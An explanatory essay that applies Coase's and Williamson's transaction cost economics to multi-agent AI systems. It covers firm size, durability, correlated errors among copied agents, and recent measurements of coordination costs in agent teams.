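# Can AI agents sustain durable organizations, and what limits them?

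## Organizations, transaction costs and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, so that it can act towards a goal. Developers now often run several agents together, with one planning the work, others writing code or searching for information, and another checking the results. A group of agents that communicate or share an environment while they work is called a multi-agent system. Developers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for these systems from companies, and some also want to build AI that can work as a company. Hadfield and Koh report in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides AI development into five stages, the last being systems that function as entire organizations.

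An organization is a group with roles, a shared purpose and a way of making decisions that bind its members. A thousand agents answering unrelated questions are not an organization. Whether agents can form a lasting one is partly a question about software, but economists have studied a version of it for almost ninety years, starting with human firms.

### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why organizations exist if prices can coordinate production without them. He observed that economists described an economy in which prices direct everything, with labour and materials moving to wherever they earn more. Inside a firm, however, a workman who moves from one department to another goes "because he is ordered to do so".

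Coase argued that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces those contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow an employer's directions, within limits, in return for pay. A single contract also helps when the work lasts a long time and the buyer cannot forecast which of several tasks will need doing. The contract states only the limits, and the buyer fills in the details later. He thought this mattered much more for labour than for goods, whose main features a buyer can specify in advance.

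A company that needs its software maintained could buy each repair separately, describing the fault, collecting offers, agreeing on a price and checking the result. This is sensible for one repair a year, but at forty a week the describing and checking would take more effort than the repairs, and the company does better to hire someone and give instructions day by day. Economists call the costs of searching, bargaining, checking and enforcing "transaction costs".

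Coase also rejected the explanation that firms exist because specialized work needs someone to coordinate it. He replied that prices already coordinate specialists, so a theory of the firm has to explain why an employer would take over that job. The same argument applies to multi-agent systems, where dividing a task between a planning agent and a coding agent creates specialists but doesn't show that an organization is the cheapest way to coordinate them.

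The same reasoning implies a limit on the size of firms. As a firm takes on more transactions, the cost of organizing each additional one rises and its managers make more mistakes, until the next transaction would cost as much inside the firm as on the open market. Economists disagree about whether cheap AI agents will make firms larger or smaller.

### Three conditions

A weakness of Coase's answer is that anyone with enough ingenuity can find a transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2009, conceded this in his prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). He held that high transaction costs explain nothing unless they differ between the market and the firm, and that a useful theory has to predict which exchanges take place in each. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he had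 already named three conditions on which that prediction depends, assuming throughout that the future is uncertain.

The first is bounded rationality: people are, in a phrase he took from Herbert Simon, "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". They cannot foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. Opportunism is "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes exploiting those gaps. Asset specificity means one or both sides have invested in something that loses value outside the relationship.

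Suppose the company hires an agent from an outside vendor to maintain its codebase. On the first day, it can choose among a dozen vendors. Six weeks later, the agent has built up detailed knowledge of the code, including which modules break together, why an odd workaround exists, and which tests fail at random. A rival's agent would need weeks to catch up, so the vendor can raise its price at renewal. But the vendor's knowledge of the code is worth nothing to any other customer, so the company can threaten to leave. Williamson observed that some assets specific to a relationship exist from the outset, while others grow through learning by doing, and that as they grow, competition among many bidders turns into bargaining between a few.

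All three conditions have to hold before this becomes a serious problem. Remove any one, and a simpler arrangement will do.

| Condition absent | What suffices, according to Williamson | In the codebase example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Bounded rationality | Planning | The parties write a contract on day one that covers every possible fault |
| Opportunism | Promise | The vendor promises fair terms at renewal and keeps its word |
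| Asset specificity | Competition | The client switches vendors overnight and loses nothing |
| None | Governance | The parties need some standing way to settle what the contract left open |

Parties can safeguard a transaction without merging. They may agree on a payment for early termination, name an arbitrator, or trade in both directions so that each has something at stake. Williamson described how such safeguards affect price. A supplier that makes no specific investment (*k* = 0) charges an ordinary market price. A supplier that invests without safeguards (*k* > 0, *s* = 0) needs a higher price to break even, because it may lose its investment. With safeguards (*k* > 0, *s* > 0), the price it needs falls again, so a client that protects its vendor recovers some of the cost through a lower price.

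When specific investments are large and serious disturbances are likely, common ownership becomes the better safeguard, and the exchange moves inside a firm. The drawback is that incentives are weaker than in a market, where each party keeps what it earns. Inside the firm, a common superior can give orders to both sides. Courts enforce contracts between separate parties, but the firm is "its own final court of ultimate appeal", in Williamson's words, and settles its internal disputes itself.

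Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost theory by 2006 and described them as broadly supportive. Almost none of this research measures transaction costs directly. Instead, researchers check whether firms chose the arrangement that the theory predicts for the kind of exchange involved. This is weaker evidence than measured costs would be, and it comes from organizations staffed by people.

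### The parts of an agent system

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several engineering guides whose terms have spread through the field. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The word "autonomously" excludes much commercial software. *Building effective agents* (December 2024) classifies a system as a workflow if programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

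An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and working memory. The working memory is called the context window, and it limits how much text the model can take into account at once. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A longer window only partly relieves the limit, because models recall information less accurately as the window fills. Anthropic calls this decline context rot and reports it in every model, though it is more gradual in some.

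Work that runs for days overflows any context window. Engineers handle this in two main ways. One is compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues in a new window that starts with the summary. The summary may drop a detail whose importance appears only later. The other is to have the agent write notes to a file and read them back when needed. Files, messages and logs stored outside any one agent form a shared record that others can read later.

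Groups of agents also need a way to divide work. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. Its subagents each start with a clean context window, may read tens of thousands of tokens, and typically return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The orchestrator doesn't receive anything left out of the summary, and more information is lost with each added layer. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code describes a flatter alternative, the agent team, whose members message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list.

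Under these definitions, many instances worked on the codebase one after another over the six weeks, rather than a single agent, and each began with an empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The notes, the task list and the history of changes to the code make up the shared record that accumulated over the six weeks.

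### How agents differ from employees

If an agent does useful work on a codebase, its operator can start fifty copies within minutes, each with the same notes, whereas a firm that wants fifty more experienced engineers must find and train them. The operator can also reset a confused agent by clearing its context window, but this also erases anything useful the agent had worked out and not written down.

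Replacing one instance of a model with another is easy if the notes are good, but switching to a different model is harder because engineers build the surrounding software to compensate for one model's habits. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up. Engineers added context resets to prevent this, and they warn that such fixes can become outdated when a newer model arrives.

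An AI agent earns no wage, and its operator's spending on computation does not go to the agent. This removes one side of Coase's employment contract, in which a person accepts direction in return for pay. A manager cannot dock an agent's salary or offer it a pension for staying. Much of the economics of organization concerns how to get people to work when most of them dislike it to some degree. Hadfield and Koh point out that designers can, at least ostensibly, build agents without any incentive to shirk.

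Copies of one model share the same weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they are prone to the same errors. Ten engineers reviewing a code change have different educations and blind spots, whereas ten instances of one model may all miss the same bug, so their agreement may prove little. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that copied agents' mistakes are more correlated than people's and so fail to cancel out. The strength of this correlation still has to be measured, and it will vary with the task and with how differently the operator instructs each copy.

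Given these differences, Williamson's conditions seem to apply unevenly to AI agents. Bounded rationality plainly holds, and the size of the context window is one measure of it. The vendor can be as opportunistic as any other firm, but it is harder to say whether the agent can be, since guile implies an interest of its own. Yet Hadfield and Koh compare training an agent to writing an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every situation that may arise. Designers cannot specify everything they want, so they cannot be certain what the agent is optimizing. For a client, an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal creates much the same difficulty as a dishonest contractor, because a general promise to act in the client's interest is not self-enforcing.

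Asset specificity changes the most. An engineer who leaves takes their familiarity with the codebase with them, but an agent's familiarity is largely stored in files, so whoever holds the files controls the asset. If the client keeps them on its own servers, a rival vendor's agent can read them immediately, and vendors can compete for the work again. If the vendor keeps them, the client is as dependent as before. Williamson noted that the parties can often design a product to be less specific, though this somewhat reduces its performance. With agents, the parties may be able to make that choice through a contract clause on who owns the files, although notes written to suit one model will be less useful to another.

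Researchers disagree about how far the comparison with human organizations goes. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, argues that any group pursuing a goal has to solve the same problems, whatever its members are made of, and that the recorded failures of multi-agent systems match those problems almost perfectly. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) maintains that a system of language-model agents is fundamentally different from a human organization, and that designers have to account for the constraints of members without bodies. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the INSEAD paper claims only that the problems are universal and leaves open which solutions will work for agents. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how an old problem can take a new form. It treats the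 tokens that agents spend on resending context and coordinating with one another as internal transaction costs, in Williamson's sense. An operator can read these costs off a bill, which isn't possible for most transaction costs in human firms.

### Four tests of durability

Firms solve some of these problems well enough to last for generations. From here on, an organization counts as durable if it does four things. It replaces members, so the work continues when any one of them leaves. It keeps its purpose as its members change. It recovers from shocks, such as losing a major customer or its records. And it secures the resources it needs to continue without depending on a gift that may stop.

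The Ford Motor Company passes all four. Henry Ford founded it in 1903. His grandson took over in 1945 and brought in managers from outside, and Henry Ford died two years later. Nobody who worked there in his time remains, but the company still makes cars and trucks. In 2006 it was able to borrow more than 20 billion dollars against nearly all its assets because lenders expected it to go on selling cars. That money carried it through the financial crisis, while General Motors and Chrysler went into bankruptcy in 2009.

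Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that began in Chicago in 1913, also lost its founder in 1947. It went on to employ some 85,000 people, so it passed the first test for more than half a century, and for most of that time its fees secured the resources it needed. It was less successful at fulfilling its purpose as an auditor, which was to give honest opinions of its clients' accounts. In 2001 the US securities regulator penalized Andersen for misleading audit reports on the company Waste Management. Its client Enron then collapsed, and in 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Clients left in large numbers, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Most of Andersen's people had moved to other firms, so the members outlasted the organization, the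 reverse of what happened at Ford.

Andersen's history is a reason to apply the tests separately. Replacing members is probably the easiest test for agents to pass, because they can be copied. But a system that replaces its members without trouble may still drift from its purpose or run only as long as someone pays for the computation.

### Who does the organizing

When an agent system passes one of the tests, people may be responsible for the result. At Anthropic, agents share the daily upkeep of a codebase by sorting feedback, planning, writing code, reviewing changes and reporting status. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* adds that people set the goals and review the output. If an agent there fails overnight and an engineer restarts it in the morning, the organization has recovered from a shock because a person intervened.

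People designed that organization and staffed it with agents, as they did with nearly all those in commercial use. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) seeks to automate more of the design. Its "AI organisation" is a layer above the individual agents that governs how they form teams and divide work, and how the system changes over time. Even so, people built the layer and decided its purpose.

In an organization that agents form themselves, people might supply the models and a shared environment, but the agents would decide the roles, the rules and how to enforce them. Many organizations are formed partly by people and partly by agents, for instance when people assign a goal and let the agents choose a leader. In these cases, it helps to ask separately who set the purpose, who assigned the roles and who can change the rules.

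Who owns the agents is a separate question from who writes their rules. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that work under one organization's oversight from agents that unrelated parties deploy and that may have conflicting aims and no common protocol. A single company can let its agents write their own rules, and agents from rival companies can meet on a platform whose rules were written entirely by people. In the codebase example, the client's agents and the vendor's agents might work alongside each other for months under a contract that neither group helped make.

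## Would AI make organizations larger or dissolve them into markets

According to Coase, a firm reaches its size limit sooner when its transactions differ in kind or take place far apart. He therefore expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms, because they let managers direct work at a distance. But a telephone also makes it easier to contact outside suppliers, and an invention that lowers costs both inside the firm and in the market can make firms either larger or smaller.

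AI agents could make it easier both to coordinate work inside a firm and to buy it from outside. Some writers predict that firms will grow far beyond their present size, perhaps until one of them runs a whole economy. Others expect firms to shrink, because agents will make it easy to buy each piece of work from outside.

### A model of the boundary

A small model with invented numbers helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a company can have a task done through the market for *m* dollars, including the cost of finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the result. Doing the same task inside the firm costs *a* + *bn*, where *n* is the number of agents working there. The constant *a* is what the task would cost with almost nobody to coordinate, and *b* is the coordination cost that each agent adds to every task. The firm grows as long as the next task is cheaper inside than outside.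 It stops where *a* + *bn* = *m*, which gives

*n* = (*m* − *a*) / *b*

| Case | *m* | *a* | *b* | Size of the firm, *n* |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 200 |
| Market cost halves | 5 | 2 | 0.04 | 75 |
| Coordination cost falls tenfold | 10 | 2 | 0.004 | 2,000 |
| Both of these changes | 5 | 2 | 0.004 | 750 |
| All three costs halve | 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 200 |

When both changes happen together, the firm ends up almost four times as large as it began, even though using the market costs half as much. If every cost halves, the firm's size doesn't change. Predicting how AI will change firm size by lowering coordination costs therefore requires knowing which cost falls faster.

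Offsetting a cut in *m* also takes a proportionally larger cut in *b*. Halving *m* reduces the firm's advantage over the market, *m* − *a*, from 8 to 3, so to stay at 200 agents the firm would have to cut *b* by more than 60 percent, to 0.015. If *m* drops to *a*, no firm is worth having, however well it coordinates, but if *b* drops to zero while *m* stays above *a*, the model puts no limit on the firm's size.

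Real coordination costs may not rise linearly, and the model omits economies of scale. Firm size in the model is also the number of agents, so a firm of 2,000 might employ only a dozen people.

### The case for larger firms

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the boldest claim about *b* in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Dai noted that companies already have reasons to grow. Large ones spread fixed costs over more output, networks become more useful as they gain users, and two monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost instead of adding a markup. Dai argued that companies still stop growing because coordination costs among people rise faster than the number of people.

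Dai then imagined a company whose workers are all AGIs "intent-aligned" to the chief executive, meaning that each tries to do what that person wants. No department would hide bad news or inflate its budget request, and none would need auditing. Dai concluded that this would eliminate almost all internal coordination costs, and saw no reason, based on efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some governments might foresee this and nationalize their productive resources to outcompete the rest.

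The costs on Dai's list all come from differences in values. Two agents that want the same thing can still overwrite each other's files, misread an instruction or wait for each other to finish. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that conflicts of interest make up nearly all of *b*.

Economists have also explained the limits on firm size by slow communication and the difficulty of passing on know-how. Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI, and they describe several ways firms could then expand. Agents generate training data as they work, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents, so the largest producers may improve fastest. Skills learned in one industry may transfer to another, and faster research may create new markets.

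The expansion could also be abrupt. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As it gets cheaper to hold unrelated capabilities in one firm, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

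The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, described fully automated firms in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). In the essay, an AI version of Google's chief executive replaces the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies review every code change and handle every negotiation, and a central version absorbs what they learn. Patel was 25 percent sure that this is roughly how firms of AGIs will work.

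Even so, Patel does not predict a single giant firm. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that a firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses supply. Planning inside a firm can be more efficient than competition in the short run, but a firm that grows too large risks drifting away from what its customers will pay for. Patel also expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. Some of the costs that Dai hoped to eliminate would then reappear between the firm and its owners.

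The most formal version of the argument concerns knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather what people know about their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can turn that knowledge into data. In one of their examples, a manager in a chain of cafés has good reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes if she owns her café, because she can still profit from that knowledge if she falls out with the chain. If head office owns the cafés, she has less reason to learn them, but head office can coordinate all the cafés.

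Suppose there are *N* similar cafés, head office can process information about *K* of them, and coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. Let α be the share of the uncoordinated value that she could realize alone. Once head office can obtain the local knowledge, central ownership creates more value whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés, α = 0.2 and a head office that can handle only 25 of them, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 4.8 to meet this condition. If AI lets head office handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below these thresholds.

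Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the prediction with evidence from earlier information technology. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also grow larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount. This evidence fits their theory, but nearly all of it predates AI agents, and much else in retailing changed at the same time. They also expect some decisions to stay local when rare situations leave little data to learn from, a signal would take too long to reach the centre, or the law requires a human to decide.

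### The case for markets

Buying from outside an organization carries transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) observes that these are often the cost of human labour, and that agents could do the same work at very low marginal cost. An agent can request quotes from many suppliers in parallel, and it can keep negotiating for months because it uses computation instead of a person's time.

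If an agent can describe each fault, compare the offers and test the results, the company that needed forty software repairs a week may no longer have a reason to hire and may go back to buying repairs one at a time.

Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy. Firms would shrink only if their internal costs fell less than the costs of using the market. They also give reasons why the market may improve less than expected. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive many more applications and spend more on screening them. Sellers may respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, but this largely did not happen. Andrey Fradkin, one of the co-authors, disclosed that he worked for Amazon, which has a large stake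 in how agents shop.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that AI will move work out of firms in at least some industries. In their "headless firm", a person states a goal through an interface that AI generates for the occasion, and specialized outside agents do the work. A thin layer of shared technical standards connects the interface to the agents. They argue that this layer makes costs grow more slowly as components are added. Linking every pair of components directly takes 190 connections for 20 components and 780 for 40, whereas linking each component once to a common standard takes 20 and 40.

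The work still needs checking, and here the argument is less secure. Leaving out constants, Klein and Wieczorek model the cost of checking a task that involves *k* providers as

*k*^γ + *qk*²

The first term covers tests of each provider separately. The assumption is that firms can reuse these tests, so γ is below 1. The second term covers results that have to agree with one another, and *q* measures how often such agreement is needed. If γ is 0.5 and a task grows from 4 providers to 16, the first term doubles while the second grows sixteenfold. The headless firm therefore suits research or content production, where a reviewer can judge each output by itself. It is poorly suited to a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to be consistent with the others.

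Their model leads to two testable predictions. Adding a provider should cost about the same however many are already connected, and the total cost of coordination per task should stay roughly stable as the number of providers grows. So far they offer only anecdotal support, such as companies swapping one search provider for another without changing what users see. They acknowledge that they assert the value of γ instead of deriving it. They also declare a conflict of interest, since both founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure of the kind they describe. This makes independent tests of the predictions more valuable.

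Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also lowers costs inside firms, but they argue that knowledge in medicine, law and software goes out of date quickly. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients, whereas a firm that does everything itself must keep up in every field. They therefore expect firms to shrink in these fields and to grow in logistics, manufacturing and other industries where knowledge is stable. Even where firms shrink, they expect a few massive companies to run the layer that connects many small specialists.

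### Why internal costs rise

The two predictions rest on different explanations of why large organizations are hard to run. If the main reason is that members want different things, giving every agent the same aim would sharply reduce *b*. It would reduce *m* much less, because a buyer's agents and a seller's agents would still serve different owners, so firms would grow. If the main reason is that large organizations have to handle so much changing information, a shared aim would help far less, and outside specialists would keep their advantage.

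Neither explanation alone settles whether AI would make firms larger or smaller. The argument from changing knowledge is stronger against medium-sized firms than against giants, because a firm with hundreds of departments can also update one specialist agent and copy it to all of them. The argument from shared aims is weaker if a firm can't be sure what its agents are optimizing, because it must then keep paying to monitor them. The prediction of smaller firms requires less trust, because a buyer who can check a finished repair doesn't need to know what the agent was trying to do. But many results are hard to check, and for those the buyer also has to worry about the agent's aims.

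Teams of copies of one model can help distinguish between the two explanations. If copies with the same instructions still coordinate badly, conflicting interests are probably not the cause.

### Platforms and responsibility

A low price for connecting to outside agents doesn't guarantee a market among equals. In *Going Headless*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) consider companies that sell specialized AI for fields such as law or accounting. Investors and founders have urged these companies to drop their own interfaces and let general-purpose agents call on their expertise. The company that runs the general-purpose agent could then build a substitute, send the work to a competitor, or use the requests to learn which services are worth copying. Open standards don't prevent any of this, so a specialist that avoids working for one large employer may still depend on one large platform.

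Hydari and Muzaffar also argue that customers in some fields pay for someone to take responsibility. An audit is useful because a licensed accountant signs it and can produce the evidence behind it. They advise firms in these fields to give up the interface if necessary but keep control of the sign-off, the records and the review process. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes the related point that the tasks a firm performs can differ from the tasks it answers for. Outside agents might do almost all the work of an audit while the accounting firm remains fully liable for the result, so whether the firm has shrunk depends on whether its size is measured by the work it does or by the work it answers for.

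Cheaper computation does little to reduce this liability. A one percent chance of a million-dollar mistake adds 10,000 dollars to the expected cost of a task, however little the agent charges. Klein and Wieczorek accept this and predict that some mid-sized firms will survive as "trust boutiques" that sell accountability while agents do the work. In the boundary model, this expected cost keeps *m* high for work with serious consequences, unless the outside supplier can credibly bear the loss.

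### Errors that copies share

Identical workers can all fail together, though Dai and Patel treat them mainly as an advantage. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents and each has a one percent chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about two agents go wrong each day and the others can carry on. If the agents share every mistake, all 200 go wrong together on about one day in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with shared mistakes the firm has a 63 percent chance of at least one total failure over 100 days.

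Real agents will fall between these extremes. The boundary model leaves out this difference because it includes only average costs. A firm can therefore be a cheaper way to organize work than a market and still be more likely to collapse.

Splitting the work among many companies helps only if their agents differ. Hadfield and Koh note that developers may copy the same agent between firms as well as within them, in which case many small companies could make the same mistake at once. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash" as a precedent for fast-moving failures. It wiped out about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse.

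### Size and durability

Size alone would not make an organization of agents durable. Arthur Andersen had 85,000 employees and still collapsed in 2002. In Dai's company, any worker is easy to replace, but the chief executive isn't. If every agent is loyal to one person, that person's death leaves the organization without a purpose. The founders could make the agents loyal to an office or a written charter instead, but someone would then have to decide who holds the office or what the charter means.

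Patel's essay gives a better reason to expect large AI firms to last. Human companies struggle to preserve their culture as people leave, while an AI firm could copy its knowledge and working habits exactly. This would help it replace members and keep its purpose. But copying would also preserve habits that no longer suit the market, so the firm would need a way to tell which to abandon before it ran out of money.

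A market of small firms can outlast every firm in it because new companies replace those that fail. A single company that rents all its agents could replace every one of them and carry on if it keeps its own records, customers and responsibility for the work. If the supplier holds all three, the company might not survive the end of the contract, even if it could hire new agents cheaply.

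## What coordination costs as agents are added

The boundary model used invented figures for *b*, the coordination cost per agent. Since 2025, researchers have started to measure this cost in teams of language-model agents.

### One fact, two agents

Suppose an agent repairing the company's login page discovers that payments fail whenever a certain time limit drops below 30 seconds. It read 40,000 tokens of code to learn this, and it reports the result to a second agent in a message of a few hundred tokens. The message may mention the time limit but omit the 30 seconds. The second agent reads it along with a dozen other messages and may think it refers to a different time limit. It could check the code, but that would repeat much of the first agent's work. It also has to reconcile this fact with everything else it has read, such as an earlier instruction to cut all time limits to 20 seconds,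 which would make payments fail if applied here.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance two agents lose by having to coordinate. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a path through a grid, that one model can usually solve when it sees the whole puzzle. They then gave each half to a separate copy of the model and let the copies exchange messages. The "collaboration tax" is the single model's average score minus the pair's. Among 11 models, the weakest lost roughly half of their success to coordination. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had smaller losses.

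Faulty reasoning was not the main cause of the loss. In the failed attempts, an agent often stated a fact that appeared in neither half of the puzzle, or neither agent asked for a value it lacked. Many pairs chose an answer before listing what both halves showed, which was the best predictor of the loss. The agent receiving the answer also tended to accept it without working through it again. Sun and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt against each of these four faults, and the pairs recovered about 38 percent of the loss, plus or minus 14 percentage points.

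The agents in each pair shared one goal, so conflicting interests can't explain what they lost. This counts against Dai's expectation that a shared aim would eliminate almost all internal coordination costs, at least for these models. The evidence is limited to artificial puzzles and teams of two. Pairs of different models did worse than the stronger model might suggest. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, but GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76.

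### How the number of channels grows

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels if each agent can talk to every other, and *n* − 1 if every message passes through a central hub. The table also shows how much time the agents would spend communicating if each channel took up one percent of the time of each agent it connects.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Channels, everyone to everyone | 45 | 4,950 |
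| Channels, central hub | 9 | 99 |
| Time each agent spends, everyone to everyone | 9% | 99% |
| Average time per agent, central hub | 1.8% | 1.98% |
| Time the hub itself spends | 9% | 99% |

A hub saves time for the other agents, but with 100 agents it would spend almost all its own time reading and writing messages. Designers can reduce its load by adding intermediate layers, though some of the original instruction may get lost as it passes through them.

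*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) compares both patterns with the behaviour of real agents. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in small organizations, rewarding the whole team for its result. One copy of the model acted as chief executive, deciding which roles the task needed and hiring up to eight other copies as specialists. People supplied the task, the message board and the hiring limit, and the agents decided how to divide the work.

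If each channel takes a fraction *c* of an agent's time, *n* agents who all talk to each other each spend *c*(*n* − 1) of their time coordinating. In a reporting tree, of which a hub is the simplest case, the average is 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*, because each of the *n* − 1 channels takes time from two agents. Zarov and colleagues found that coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. Starting from 12 percent for two agents, the tree formula gives about 21 percent for nine, and the all-to-all formula gives 96 percent. The agents therefore coordinated much more like a hierarchy than like a group in which everyone talks to everyone, although the specialists in larger teams also coordinated with each other.

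During training, large teams scored best when they spent 15 to 20 percent of their time coordinating, and teams that spent much less or much more scored below average. The number of messages is a poor guide to their value. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of collaboration over long tasks, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four main models and ranked third in success.

### Contextual transaction cost

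Counting channels treats every message as equally costly. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, proposes a finer measure based on Coase and Williamson. Agents working together mostly need to pass on context, meaning the instructions, evidence and partial results required for the next step. "Contextual transaction cost" is the cost of making this context usable when it crosses a boundary between agents, memory systems or tools. For each event in a run it equals

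*w*₁τ + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*C* + *w*₄*D* + *w*₅*V* + *w*₆*G*

where the weights *w* determine how much each part counts. Adding up all the events gives the cost of the run.

| Term | Meaning | In the login example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| τ | Tokens and waiting time | Writing and reading the message |
| *H* | A handoff between agents | The first agent passes on its work |
| *C* | Compression loss | The 30 seconds drop out |
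| *D* | Semantic drift | "Time limit" comes to mean a different one |
| *V* | Verification burden | The second agent reopens the code |
| *G* | Governance cost | Someone records and approves the change |

A team of agents is worth forming if its gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking outweigh the added coordination, computation and risk.

Liu first tested the idea on 8,000 simulated tasks, comparing a lone agent with six kinds of team. Teams that used a shared record were 7.6 points more efficient than the lone agent, while teams under a manager were 7.9 points less efficient and debating committees 12.7 points less. The test used no language models, and Liu chose the rules that made some tasks harder to coordinate than others. Efficiency fell from 18 in the quarter of cases with the lowest contextual transaction cost to below 2 in the quarter with the highest, but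 some of that fall follows from the definition, because the efficiency score is divided by a total that includes this cost.

The second test used 80 runs of real but fairly small models, and the lone agent was the most efficient. With three commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the shared record raised average quality from 92 to 94, but it also raised the index of contextual transaction cost from 0.9 to 9.8 and lowered efficiency from 81 to 45. Two weaker open models gained more in quality, from 69 for a lone agent to 76 for a pipeline of agents working in sequence. Each of these averages is based on 8 or 12 runs, too few to establish a difference of two points. For now, the formula is more useful as a checklist of what to measure than for predicting which team will do best.

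### One agent against several

A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, which also does better when given more. *PACE* (2026) warns that comparing a team with one pass through a single model confuses the benefits of coordination with those of repeated attempts and longer thinking.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave lone agents and teams the same token budget. The final version, published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, covers 260 configurations, each combining a benchmark, a model and a way of organizing the agents. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The study compared a lone agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together, subagents under an orchestrator, peers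 who debated, and an orchestrator whose subagents could also talk to each other.

Averaged over all the benchmarks and arrangements, teams of agents did 0.3 percent worse than lone agents, but results varied widely by task. Teams gained the most in financial analysis, where an orchestrator and its subagents scored 0.631 on average against a lone agent's 0.349, an 80.8 percent improvement. One subagent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. Teams lost the most in Minecraft planning, where independent agents scored 0.170 against a lone agent's 0.568, a 70.0 percent drop. A lone agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. Under an orchestrator, separate agents looked up the recipe and checked the inventory, which added messages without saving any work.

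Teams also needed more turns (rounds of reasoning and response). A lone agent averaged 7.2 turns, a team under an orchestrator 27.7, and the mixed arrangement 44.3. Extrapolating from small teams, Kim and colleagues predict about 157 turns for ten agents. They expect that on a fixed computation budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four will have too little left for its own reasoning.

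The study also uses the tokens in agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. On this measure, called "trace-level error amplification", a lone agent is set at 1. Independent agents scored 17.2, and agents with an orchestrator that checked results before combining them scored 4.4. The rate of failed tasks differed much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a lone agent. Central checking still caught particular kinds of mistake, such as omitting relevant context, which happened in 16 to 25 percent of cases without it and 8 percent with it.

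Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict performance. It explains a modest share of the variation in performance across configurations left out of the fitting (*R*² = 0.373). A simpler version that includes only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little. The full version is more useful for ranking arrangements, and picks the best one in 87 percent of held-out configurations.

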